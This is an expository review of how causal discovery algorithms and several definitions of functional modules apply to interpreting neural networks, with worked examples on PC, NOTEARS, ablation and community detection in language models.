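# Identifying functional modules in neural networks through causal structure discovery

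## Background: network components, causal graphs and learning a graph from data

Causal discovery methods use statistics to infer from data which variables influence which others. Biologists use them to infer which genes regulate one another. Anyone who has a trained neural network's weights can collect similar data by running the network on thousands of inputs and recording the activity of every internal unit. The question is whether an algorithm can use these recordings to identify the network's functional components and how they affect one another.

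Most research on the internals of neural networks starts with a guess about what procedure the network follows, then tests the guess by changing the network's internal activity. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, object that testing one guess after another takes a lot of effort, and that for some systems, such as a network trained on protein folding, nobody understands the task well enough to guess. They also point out that a grouping need not be causal. For example, grouping neurons by the inputs they respond to gives a shorter description of a network, but it doesn't predict what would happen if one of the groups were switched off. A causal graph can be used to predict this. The groups of interest here are functional modules, which are roughly sets of components that together carry out a function, though researchers disagree about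 the exact definition.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a list of numbers for each token, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the lists without replacing them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write one layer as two additions, with H for the stream:

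H′ = H + Attention(H), then H″ = H′ + MLP(H′)

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. A few heads have known functions. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) lists induction heads, which support learning from examples in the prompt, and successor heads, which handle ordered sequences. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately and is made up of neurons, each of which outputs a single number. Heads and MLP blocks all read from the residual stream and write back to it, so, as *MURANO* (2026) notes, one can draw the flow of information between them as a graph.

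Single neurons are awkward units of study because many of them fire for unrelated inputs. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of active units:

SAE(H) = W_dec · φ(W_enc · H + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ H

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned weights, the b terms are learned offsets and φ is a simple nonlinear function. The SAE has many more units than the stream has dimensions, but a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one input. Each unit represents a direction in the network's activations, called a feature. The SAE reconstructs the activations only approximately, so a graph over features describes an approximation of the network. A neuron, an attention head, an MLP block or an SAE feature counts as a component when a method treats it as a single variable.

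Researchers test what a component does by interfering with it. In ablation, they replace its activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, while the network runs. If some behaviour then breaks, the component contributed to it.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one saved from a different input. For example, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) save activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" and insert them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched component carries information about the landmark, not just about the language or the form of the sentence.

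### Causal graphs

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, some outside inputs, and a function for each variable that computes its value from other variables and the outside inputs. The variables that enter a function directly are the parents of the variable it computes. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child. If no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. An intervention replaces one or more of the functions. Saulus and colleagues call it hard if the replacement is a constant and soft otherwise.

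A feedforward network fits this form easily. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small one as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are layers of hidden units and Y is the output. Setting a neuron to zero is then a hard intervention, and replacing a group of units with a linear function plus an offset is a soft one. The network is deterministic once the input is given, whereas most causal discovery methods assume that every variable has some noise of its own. This is one reason their assumptions fit networks poorly.

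In *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019), an arrow A → B means that if someone holds every other variable in the graph fixed and forces A to vary, B also varies, but forcing B to vary does not change A.

Without experiments, causal discovery has to rely on independence between variables. Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one does not help predict the other. Three components, A, B and C, are enough to show what independence can and cannot reveal about a causal graph.

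Suppose that in the chain A → B → C, A varies from input to input with variance 1, B equals A plus noise, and C equals B plus noise, where both noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1. A and C then have a correlation of about 0.58. But A affects C only through B, so among runs with the same value of B, A and C are independent.

In the fork A ← B → C, B drives both A and C. As in the chain, A and C are correlated, but the correlation vanishes given B. With suitable numbers, the two structures even produce identical data, so no quantity of recordings would be enough to distinguish them. For example, if B has variance 2, A is half of B plus noise of variance ½, and C is B plus noise of variance 1, every variance and correlation matches the chain's.

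In the collider A → B ← C, A and C are independent but become dependent once B is known, because a high B and a low A suggest that C was high. If B is the sum of A, C and noise, each with variance 1, A and C have a correlation of −0.5 given B. Neither a chain nor a fork produces this pattern, so we can identify a collider from recordings alone.

An intervention can distinguish the chain A → B → C from the fork A ← B → C when recordings alone cannot. If we set A to 2 on every run, B and C average 2 in the chain. In the fork they stay at their old average of 0, because the intervention removes B's effect on A, and A affects neither B nor C. B and C would also stay at 0 in the reversed chain C → B → A, so this experiment alone does not prove the fork, but setting B would distinguish all three graphs.

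| Structure | A and C | A and C given B | Setting A moves | Setting B moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A → B → C | dependent | independent | B and C | C |
| Reversed chain A ← B ← C | dependent | independent | nothing | A |
| Fork A ← B → C | dependent | independent | nothing | A and C |
| Collider A → B ← C | independent | dependent | B | nothing |

DAGs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. The two chains and the fork make up one class, and the collider is alone in another. Two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and contain the same colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them (restated in Taeb, Guo and Henckel, 2025, *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets*).

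Inferring a graph from independences requires assumptions about how the two relate. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) set out the usual assumptions in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*.

Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of all variables that are not downstream of it, given its parents. Once its direct causes are known, more distant causes give no further information about it.

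Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. It fails when effects cancel. Suppose each unit of X raises Y by 2, each unit of Y raises Z by 3, and each unit of X also directly lowers Z by 6. The effects along the two routes from X to Z sum to zero, so X and Z look independent, and a method that assumes faithfulness wrongly removes the arrow from X to Z.

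Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no unmeasured variable influences two or more measured ones. If someone measures Y and Z but not a common cause of both, an algorithm that assumes sufficiency will join Y and Z directly. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls violations of this assumption inevitable in practice, since nobody can always observe every variable.

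### Learning a graph from data

Constraint-based methods build the graph from independence tests. The standard one is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Glymour and colleagues demonstrate it on four variables whose true graph is X → Z ← Y with a further arrow Z → W:

1. Connect every pair of variables with an undirected edge, which gives six edges.
2. Test each pair for independence. X and Y are independent, so the edge between them goes.
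3. Test the connected pairs again, given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. X and W are independent given Z, and so are Y and W, which removes two more edges.
4. Look for unconnected pairs that share a neighbour. X and Y both connect to Z, and the test that separated them did not need Z, so Z must be a collider: X → Z ← Y.
5. Direct the remaining edges so that no new collider and no cycle appears. W → Z would make a collider out of X, Z and W, so the last arrow is Z → W.

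PC recovers the whole graph in this example. More often it returns an equivalence class, with some edges left undirected. For the chain or the fork above, it would return A – B – C.

The number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours a variable has. Glymour and colleagues estimate that PC can handle at least tens of thousands of variables when the graph is sparse and the tests are simple. Dense graphs are impractical. Errors can also spread. If a test wrongly indicates independence, PC deletes a true edge, which can hide a collider, and later steps then direct other edges based on the error. Averin and colleagues regard reliable tests as the most fragile requirement in practice. A related algorithm, FCI (Fast Causal Inference), drops the assumption of causal sufficiency and marks where there may be a hidden common cause, but it needs many more tests.

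Score-based methods assign each candidate graph a score and search for the highest-scoring one. A typical score measures how probable the graph makes the data, minus a penalty for each parameter. Without the penalty, adding arrows would never lower the score. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for instance, is the log-likelihood minus half the logarithm of the sample size for each parameter.

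The search is the hard part because the number of possible DAGs grows so quickly, from 25 on three variables to 543 on four and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. Finding the best-scoring DAG is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, and exact searches are limited to a few dozen variables. Greedy equivalence search (GES) instead starts from an empty graph, adds whichever edge improves the score most until no addition helps, then deletes edges in the same way. Each step moves between equivalence classes rather than single DAGs. Under certain assumptions, GES finds the best graph as the amount of data grows without limit, but this is not guaranteed with a finite sample.

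Continuous optimisation avoids stepping from graph to graph. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, introduced the approach with a method known as NOTEARS. It puts all possible arrows among d variables into one d × d table of weights, W, in which a nonzero entry in row i and column j means an arrow from i to j. Each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. With the n recordings stacked as the rows of a data table X, NOTEARS minimises

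F(W) = (1/2n) · ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁

subject to

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

The first term of F is the squared error in predicting every variable from its parents. The second term is a sparsity penalty, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty pushes the weights of weak arrows to zero.

The condition h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0 keeps the graph of d variables free of cycles. W∘W is the table with every weight squared, so that positive and negative weights cannot cancel. The i-th diagonal entry of its k-th power sums the products of squared weights along all routes of k arrows from variable i back to itself. The matrix exponential, exp, sums all the powers, dividing the k-th by k factorial, and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal. A graph without cycles has no routes that return to their starting point, so only the zeroth power contributes to the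 trace. It contributes d, which the formula subtracts. For two variables with weight a one way and b the other, h is 2cosh(ab) − 2. This is zero if either arrow is missing, about 0.01 for weights of 1 and 0.1, and about 1.09 if both weights are 1.

Because h changes smoothly with the weights, standard numerical software can solve the optimisation problem. NOTEARS solves a series of ordinary minimisation problems, usually fewer than ten, that penalise cycles, and then sets every weight below a chosen threshold to zero. It may not find the best overall solution, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of variables. *Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) mentions two later methods based on the same idea: GOLEM, which replaces the squared error with a likelihood, and DAGMA, which uses a different formula for acyclicity.

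NOTEARS gives every arrow a direction, even where PC would leave the direction undetermined. It chooses directions by comparing the sizes of the errors. In the three-variable example, with a large sample and ignoring the sparsity penalty, the squared-error term is 1.5 for the chain and 1.75 for the fork, so NOTEARS chooses the chain. It would do so even if the fork had produced the data, because the two produce identical recordings. The choice is correct if all the noises have equal variance, as they do in the chain, but this cannot be confirmed from the data alone.

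Most researchers compare a learned graph with the true one using the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to turn one into the other. Suppose the true edges are X → Z, Y → Z and Z → W, and an algorithm returns X → Z, Z → Y and X → W. One edge is reversed, one is missing and one is extra, so the SHD is 3. Taeb and colleagues describe another common version that counts a reversal twice, which would give an SHD of 4.

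An SHD is hard to interpret without a baseline. Zheng and colleagues ran NOTEARS and a fast version of greedy search on measurements of 11 proteins and phospholipids in human immune cells, for which biologists have agreed on a graph with 20 arrows. Both methods scored an SHD of 22, which is worse than the 20 that a graph with no arrows would have scored.

SHD also gives every wrong arrow the same weight. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, compare two faulty versions of a five-variable graph, each differing from the true graph by one edge. The version with an extra arrow still predicts the effect of every single-variable intervention correctly, given enough data, while the one with a reversed arrow gets 8 of the 20 possible cause-and-effect pairs wrong.

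## What counts as a functional module

An algorithm for finding modules needs a rule for deciding which components belong together. Researchers use at least four such rules, and they can produce different modules even in a network with two hidden neurons.

Suppose neurons A and B both receive input X with the same weight, so they always fire together. A feeds only output P, and B feeds only output Q. Whether A and B form a module depends on the definition.

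### Four definitions and one test case

One definition uses only the wiring. A module is a group of components with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network, measured by the share of connection weight that leaves the group. A and B have no direct connection, so whether they belong to the same module depends on the weights around them. If all four weights equal 1, the best division of the network into two groups separates A and B. If the two weights from X rise to 10, the best division cuts off a single output and keeps A and B together.

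Under a coactivity definition, a module is a group of components that are active on the same inputs, as measured by the correlation between their activity. A and B have a correlation of 1, so they belong to the same module.

A module can also be a group of components whose ablation lowers performance on the same task. For example, if ablating component A ruins task P but leaves task Q intact, and ablating component B does the opposite, then A and B belong to different modules. If P and Q were counted as one task, A and B would belong to the same module.

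A fourth definition, based on causal graphs, is that a module is a group of components with similar causes and similar effects. *Large-Scale Differentiable Causal Discovery of Factor Graphs* (2022) bases a discovery method on the assumption that many variables share similar sets of parents and children, as genes do when they act together in programs. The graph's rank measures this sharing. It is roughly the number of patterns of parents and children needed to describe all the arrows, and might be 20 for a graph of thousands of variables. This definition puts A and B in different modules because they share a parent, X, but no child.

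| Definition | Measure | A and B | Can modules overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | share of connection weight leaving the group | depends on the weights | not in the usual algorithms |
| Coactivity | correlation across inputs | together | yes, though most clustering algorithms forbid it |
| Removal | drop in performance on each task | apart | yes |
| Shared causes and effects | similarity of parents and of children | apart | yes, unless the sets must be identical |

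Coactivity is the easiest of these to measure because it needs only recordings, but recordings cannot show which of the two neurons feeds P. An independence test would find A independent of P given B, and B independent of P given A, so the PC algorithm could delete both arrows. Setting A to zero shows that A feeds P, because P changes and Q does not. Anyone who merges A and B into one module can no longer predict that result.

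### Groups of densely connected neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested the connectivity definition on image classifiers. They drew each network as an undirected graph whose edges have the absolute values of the weights, and scored a division into k groups by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the connections that leave group i. vol(Xᵢ) is the sum, over the neurons in the group, of the weights of all their connections, so connections inside the group count twice. A low score means the groups are well separated. In the test case with equal weights, the groups {A, P} and {X, B, Q} score 1/3 + 1/5, or about 0.53.

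Finding the best division is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues used a fast approximation, spectral clustering, to divide the network into 12 groups. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) points out that such algorithms return the requested number of groups even if the network has no such structure. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies.

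Many of the trained networks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. These included fully connected networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and all six large networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Mid-sized convolutional networks trained on a smaller collection mostly were not, unless their training combined dropout with pruning, which deletes small weights.

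Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, both images came from the same class, and the network had to name that class. In the other, the network had to add the two class numbers, so it could usefully process each half separately. As predicted, the networks trained to add were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were no lower in absolute terms.

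Even clear clusters in the weights may not correspond to separate functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), networks with moderately high structural modularity sometimes had almost no functional modularity. One way to check a cluster is the lesion test in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which sets all weights into and out of the cluster to zero. The overall drop in accuracy indicates how important the cluster is. If accuracy drops much more for some classes than for others, the cluster's neurons probably work together on those classes.

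Weight clustering cannot provide a causal graph by itself. The graph that Filan and colleagues cluster is undirected and takes no account of the data. A heavy connection from a neuron that never fires counts as much as one that carries information on every input.

### Upstream and downstream similarity

A and B look similar from the input side but different from the output side. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, measured how often such disagreement occurs in trained networks by comparing four ways of scoring the similarity of two hidden units.

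Two of the measures are "upstream", meaning that they depend on how inputs drive the units. One is the covariance of the units' activity across inputs. The other is input sensitivity, which is high if small changes to the same pixels affect the activity of both units. A and B get the maximum normalised score on both measures.

The two "downstream" measures depend on how the units affect the output. Output sensitivity is high if small changes to either unit change the same final outputs, and it is zero for A and B. The other measure uses the second derivative of the loss, which shows whether one unit's effect on the loss depends on the other unit's activity. This is also zero for A and B if the loss adds an error for P to an error for Q, but not if P and Q are rival class scores, because each score's effect on the loss then depends on the other score.

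Lange and colleagues then grouped the units so as to maximise a modularity score from network science. It can be written as

Q = Σ_c (s_c − a_c²)

where s_c is the fraction of all similarity that lies between members of cluster c, and a_c is the fraction that involves its members at all, counting half for pairs with one member outside. The squared term is the similarity to expect inside the cluster by chance. Two equal clusters with no similarity between them score 0.5, and putting every unit in one cluster scores 0. The formula allows a unit to belong partly to several clusters, but the experiments gave each unit to only one.

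In one study, researchers trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. They grouped units using upstream measures, based on how units respond to inputs, and downstream measures, based on how units affect outputs. Measures within each family mostly agreed on which units belong together, but there was little agreement between the two families. The same gap appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly.

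This counts against methods that cluster recorded activity to find the groups that matter for the output. However, the evidence comes from very small networks, and Lange and colleagues note that digit recognition may not have a meaningful modular solution.

Dropout raised Q more than any other form of regularisation did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading functions over many units. It seems to turn units into near-copies of each other, presumably so that one can replace another that is switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain dropout's effect on weight clusters. If so, a high modularity score can indicate spare copies as well as a division of labour.

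### Finding modules with weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had already objected to clustering neurons at all. Two functions can share a neuron and still use different weights to reach it, so a neuron may be no more than a wire. They define a module as the subset of weights that a network needs for a chosen function, and find it as follows:

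1. Train the network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
3. Train only these probabilities, on examples of the chosen function, with a penalty for keeping weights.
4. Keep the weights whose probability ends above 0.5 and delete the rest.

Modules found in this way can overlap, and Csordás and colleagues measure the overlap with two ratios. Intersection over union divides the number of shared weights by the number of weights used by at least one of the two functions. Intersection over minimum divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller module. If one function needs 100 weights and another needs the same 100 plus 300 more, the first ratio is 0.25 and the second is 1, because the smaller module lies entirely inside the larger one.

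In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The modules for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so the networks had specialised to some degree. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

In another experiment, the networks had to add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. One adder could have served both pairs, but the networks learned addition separately for each. With only the weights for the first pair, a feedforward network got 100% of the first sums right and 1% of the second. Without those weights, it got 20% of the first sums right and 94% of the second. A recurrent network showed a cleaner separation, getting 2% of the first sums and 100% of the second after the same deletion.

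Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. This shows that "the same function" is ambiguous. Both adders perform the same operation, but removing one does not harm the other's sums, so they are two modules under the removal definition. Defining modules by shared causes and effects would also separate them, since they have different inputs and outputs.

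The method needs someone to name the function first, which limits its use on networks that nobody understands. It also finds each module separately and does not show whether one module passes its results to another.

### Grouping neurons in language models by activity

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, do not need to name functions in advance. Their method, ULCMOD, sorts the MLP neurons of all layers into K modules and simultaneously sorts a collection of texts into K topics. Each module comes paired with the texts on which its neurons are most active. The method maximises

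L = ξ × B, with B = K / Σₖ 1/(|Uₖ||Sₖ|)

Here ξ is the average activation over all matched pairs of neurons and texts, after adjusting for how active each neuron usually is. |Uₖ| and |Sₖ| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module k. B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, counted in neuron–text pairs, and it heavily penalises tiny modules. Two modules of 100 pairs each give B = 100, but modules of 199 pairs and 1 pair give about 2. The algorithm moves each neuron in turn to the module where it raises L most, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

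Yu and colleagues tested ULCMOD on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used 8,400 texts in seven categories, including coding, mathematics and translation. ULCMOD reached a higher L than five standard clustering methods in every setting, which is unsurprising since the other methods are not designed to maximise L.

As a more independent check, a simple linear classifier predicted a text's category from the average activity of each module. On 1,400 held-out texts, with 15 modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 79% using modules from k-means, the best of the standard methods in that setting. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time. So the modules carry information about topic, but ordinary clustering recovers most of it.

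ULCMOD assigns each neuron to exactly one module. Yu and colleagues call this a simplification and suggest looking for a neuron's other roles afterwards. Researchers also choose the number of modules. With 10 modules, one covers algorithmic programming, and with 20 that module splits into several, including one for debugging. This could reflect a real hierarchy, but going from 10 modules to 20 would split some of them even if there were no hierarchy.

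The evaluation involved no ablation, so it does not show whether the model needs its "programming" module to write programs, let alone whether that module affects the one for mathematics. ULCMOD would put neurons A and B in the same module.

### Coactive features tested by intervention

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) also start from coactivity but then intervene on the groups they find. For each prompt, they take the five most active SAE features per token in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and connect two features in adjacent layers if their activity across the prompt correlates above 0.9. After removing features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treat each remaining connected group as a candidate module.

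For a question about China's capital, one group represents China and another represents capital cities. Deng and colleagues call the first kind of group a concept and the second a relation. They ablated one group and amplified another from a different prompt, then checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For example, ablating the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group should change the model's answer from "Beijing" to "Abuja".

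| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Using only the most influential feature of each group lowered the success rates for countries to 83%, 83% and 75%, so the other features in each group also contribute. The country groups were fairly specific, since ablating them left accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. The verb groups were not, since ablating them cut accuracy on country facts to 73%.

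These results show that some coactive groups have predictable effects on the output, which ULCMOD's evaluation could not show. But Deng and colleagues chose the groups by hand, partly based on the effects of ablating them. The tasks were also small, and the model already did all of them perfectly.

Deng and colleagues draw an arrow from each feature to the correlated feature in the next layer, but the arrows show only correlation and layer order. Two features that fire only on the word "China" in a prompt could have a correlation close to 1 even if neither influences the other, for example because both read the same signal from the residual stream. The interventions test how each group affects the answer. Testing whether the China group affects the capital-city group would require ablating the first and measuring the second.

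Groups within one prompt cannot overlap, because any shared feature would merge them. Groups from different prompts can share features, and the groups for different translation languages share a few.

### Shared responses to changes in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, group attention heads by how they respond to changes in the training data. A head's susceptibility to a token is the response to expect if that token, in its context, became slightly more common in the data. They estimate it without retraining, by making many small random changes to the head's weights and computing

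χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the resulting rise in the model's overall loss, ℓ is its loss on the chosen token and L is its average loss. After adjusting for each head's average, a negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, because changes that damage the head's work also make the token less likely. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses the token. This resembles the removal definition, with small damage to weights in place of ablation. It should separate A from B whenever P and Q matter for different tokens.

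*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker et al., 2025) compares the reasoning to how biologists find gene modules, which are groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together as conditions change.

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. For each layer, they arranged the susceptibilities in a table of tokens by heads and used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table. The strongest pattern was nearly the same for all heads and explained 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. The next explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but its values were positive for the five heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, and negative for the other eleven. They found the circuit in all four models they trained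 from different random starting points.

Recovering a known circuit is better evidence than a plausible label, but this is only one circuit in a tiny model, and a third pattern matched the known bracket-matching heads less clearly. Every head has a value on every pattern, so modules can overlap, but researchers must choose how large a value counts as membership. The analysis also omits the order in which heads act. In the induction circuit, first-layer heads pass information to second-layer heads, but the principal component only groups the five heads together.

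*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) applies susceptibilities to a 14-million-parameter model and finds 510 clusters, half of which match SAE features from a larger model. Each cluster groups token sequences that affect the heads in similar ways, so the clusters describe what the model responds to rather than how computation is divided among its components.

### Combining activity and effect

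*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel et al., 2026) combines upstream and downstream information in one score. The score estimates how much each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B matters for a prediction by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the predicted token's log-probability. The researchers computed this score at the end of each of 10 million prompts and kept the top five neurons per layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance and divided the resulting graph into communities.

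A community had to pass three tests on new prompts. Ablating it had to change the model's prediction substantially. Ablating nearly all MLP neurons in the same layers also had to change the prediction, to show that those layers mattered. And keeping the community while ablating the other MLP neurons in those layers had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged. For 10.3% of prompts, some community of at most 128 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for shuffled communities. Requiring a single community to account for at least 12 layers reduced the 10.3% to 3.3%.

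Small reusable groups exist, but this method finds them for only a minority of predictions. It analyzes only the last token of a prompt. Each division of the graph puts a neuron in just one community, though Shilov and colleagues allow some overlap by pooling divisions at six levels of detail. The links between neurons have no direction, and the tests measure a community's effect on the prediction, not on other communities.

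One community consists of six neurons, in six different layers, that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of ablation by KL divergence, which is 0 when the prediction does not change. Ablating the six neurons gave a median of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an". When they instead ablated all 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers except these six and four others that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts, the median was 0.053.

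They then removed every possible combination of neurons from this community, with the rest of those layers still ablated. Removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Removing the two most useful together raised it to 0.65, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. Other communities behave differently. In one that copies names from the prompt, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. But for the "an" community, an algorithm that ablated one neuron at a time would find almost no effect from any of the six, and could leave all of them out of the causal graph.

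## What a causal edge means inside a trained network

The neurons that determine which word follows "an" are easy to miss, even though a trained network offers almost ideal conditions for experiments. Besides recording every component, researchers can set any of them to any value and repeat a run exactly, which biologists cannot do with genes.

The order of computation also fixes the direction of every possible arrow. Within one run, a head in layer 3 can affect a head in layer 7 but not the reverse, and heads in the same layer cannot affect each other. Recordings alone could not distinguish the chain A → B → C from the fork A ← B → C, but if A's layer comes before B's, the fork is impossible. The remaining task is to find which earlier components are the parents of each later one.

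*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that a network's whole computation can serve as its causal graph, but that this graph is too large to interpret directly. In a transformer, every attention head can affect every head in a later layer through the residual stream. GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019, has 384 heads across 24 layers, which makes 70,656 possible edges between heads. Interventions on single neurons don't narrow the graph down much. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) points out that they reveal a link to every downstream neuron and so reproduce the architecture.

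Researchers therefore look for effects that are large on the inputs they care about. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a component z as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where m is some measure of the output on input x, z₁ is the component's normal value, and do(z = z₂) means setting it to z₂ instead. If a model normally gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and ablating a head lowers this to 0.3, the head's indirect effect is 0.6. For an arrow between two components, m measures the second component's activity, and the experimenter holds the other components in the graph fixed.

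Whether to draw an edge from A to C depends on which interventions the graph is meant to predict. Suppose C = max(0, A + B − 5), and on real inputs A never exceeds 3 and B never exceeds 1. C is then always 0, and no realistic change to A affects it. Setting A to 10 would make C positive, although the weight from A to C is the same in both cases.

### Components without independent noise

Because the input determines every activation exactly, two components can carry identical information. Suppose Y always equals 2X, and a later component Z equals Y plus noise from unrecorded parts of the network. If X and the noise both have variance 1, X and Y each have a correlation of 0.89 with Z. The PC algorithm still deletes both edges and leaves Z with no parents, as it could in the earlier example of neurons A and B, because Y doesn't help predict Z once X is known, and vice versa. *Causal discovery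 for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes this double deletion.

Score-based methods instead give "Z is Y plus noise" and "Z is 2X plus noise" the same score, because both fit every recording equally well and need one arrow each. The order of computation does not separate them if X and Y both come before Z, but an experiment does. When we set Y to 0 and let X vary as usual, Z stops following X if Y is its parent and keeps following X if X is its parent.

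Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, found the same failure in US census data. They took five variables for 3,000 people, including annual income and adjusted income, which is annual income multiplied by a constant. PC connected the two incomes to each other and to nothing else. The researchers' own method, DGES, connected them to age, sex and occupation as well. It works in three steps:

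1. Find the smallest sets of variables in which one variable is an exact function of the others.
2. Run greedy equivalence search, ignoring any independence that arises only because some variables determine others.
3. Search exhaustively over these sets and their neighbours for the graph with the fewest arrows that still fits.

The third step assumes that the true graph is the sparsest one that fits. If V₃ = V₁ + V₂ and V₄ = V₃ + noise, then V₄ also equals V₁ + V₂ + noise. That second description needs two arrows into V₄ instead of one, so the method correctly draws a single arrow from V₃. It would draw the same arrow, incorrectly, if V₄ took its input from V₁ and V₂.

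To rule out such cases, Li and colleagues' guarantee requires a variable to have fewer parents in a deterministic set than the set's size minus one. The case Y = 2X fails this condition because the set {X, Y} has two members and Z has one parent in it, and 1 is not less than 1. Even in the census data, DGES drew an arrow from adjusted income to annual income, although adjusted income is calculated from annual income.

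A bigger obstacle for networks is that the guarantee covers only arrows with a noisy variable at one or both ends. In a fully recorded network, every hidden component is an exact function of its parents, so the guarantee covers none of the arrows between hidden components. Li and colleagues say that for a chain of exact functions, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, the method may connect all three pairs, and that finding the structure inside such a set usually takes stronger assumptions, such as linear effects with non-Gaussian noise. The version of DGES in the software library causal-learn skips the third step by default, so it can leave redundant arrows that this step would remove.

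Interventions offer a more direct solution. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) uses them to learn chain reactions, in which each event determines the next. Saulus and colleagues set neurons in a trained network to resampled values, which gives each neuron variation that does not come from the input. In the example above, Y would no longer always equal 2X, and only the true parent would still predict Z.

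### Effects that cancel

Cancelling effects can break faithfulness inside a network too. Suppose A feeds C directly with weight +1. A also feeds B with weight 1, and B feeds C with weight −1. If B has another input, U, then B = A + U and

C = A − B + noise = −U + noise

A and C are independent, so PC deletes the edge between them. They become dependent given B, so PC marks B as a collider and returns A → B ← C. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the same example, in which a simpler but incorrect graph fits the data.

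In a network, the order of computation rules this answer out, because B comes before C. The order also suggests a better method, which is to regress each component on all earlier ones. Regressing C on A and B together gives the correct weights, +1 and −1. Cancellation is therefore a greater danger to methods that begin by testing pairs than to this regression. But the regression works only because of U, since without it B equals A exactly, and weights of +5 and −5 fit as well as +1 and −1.

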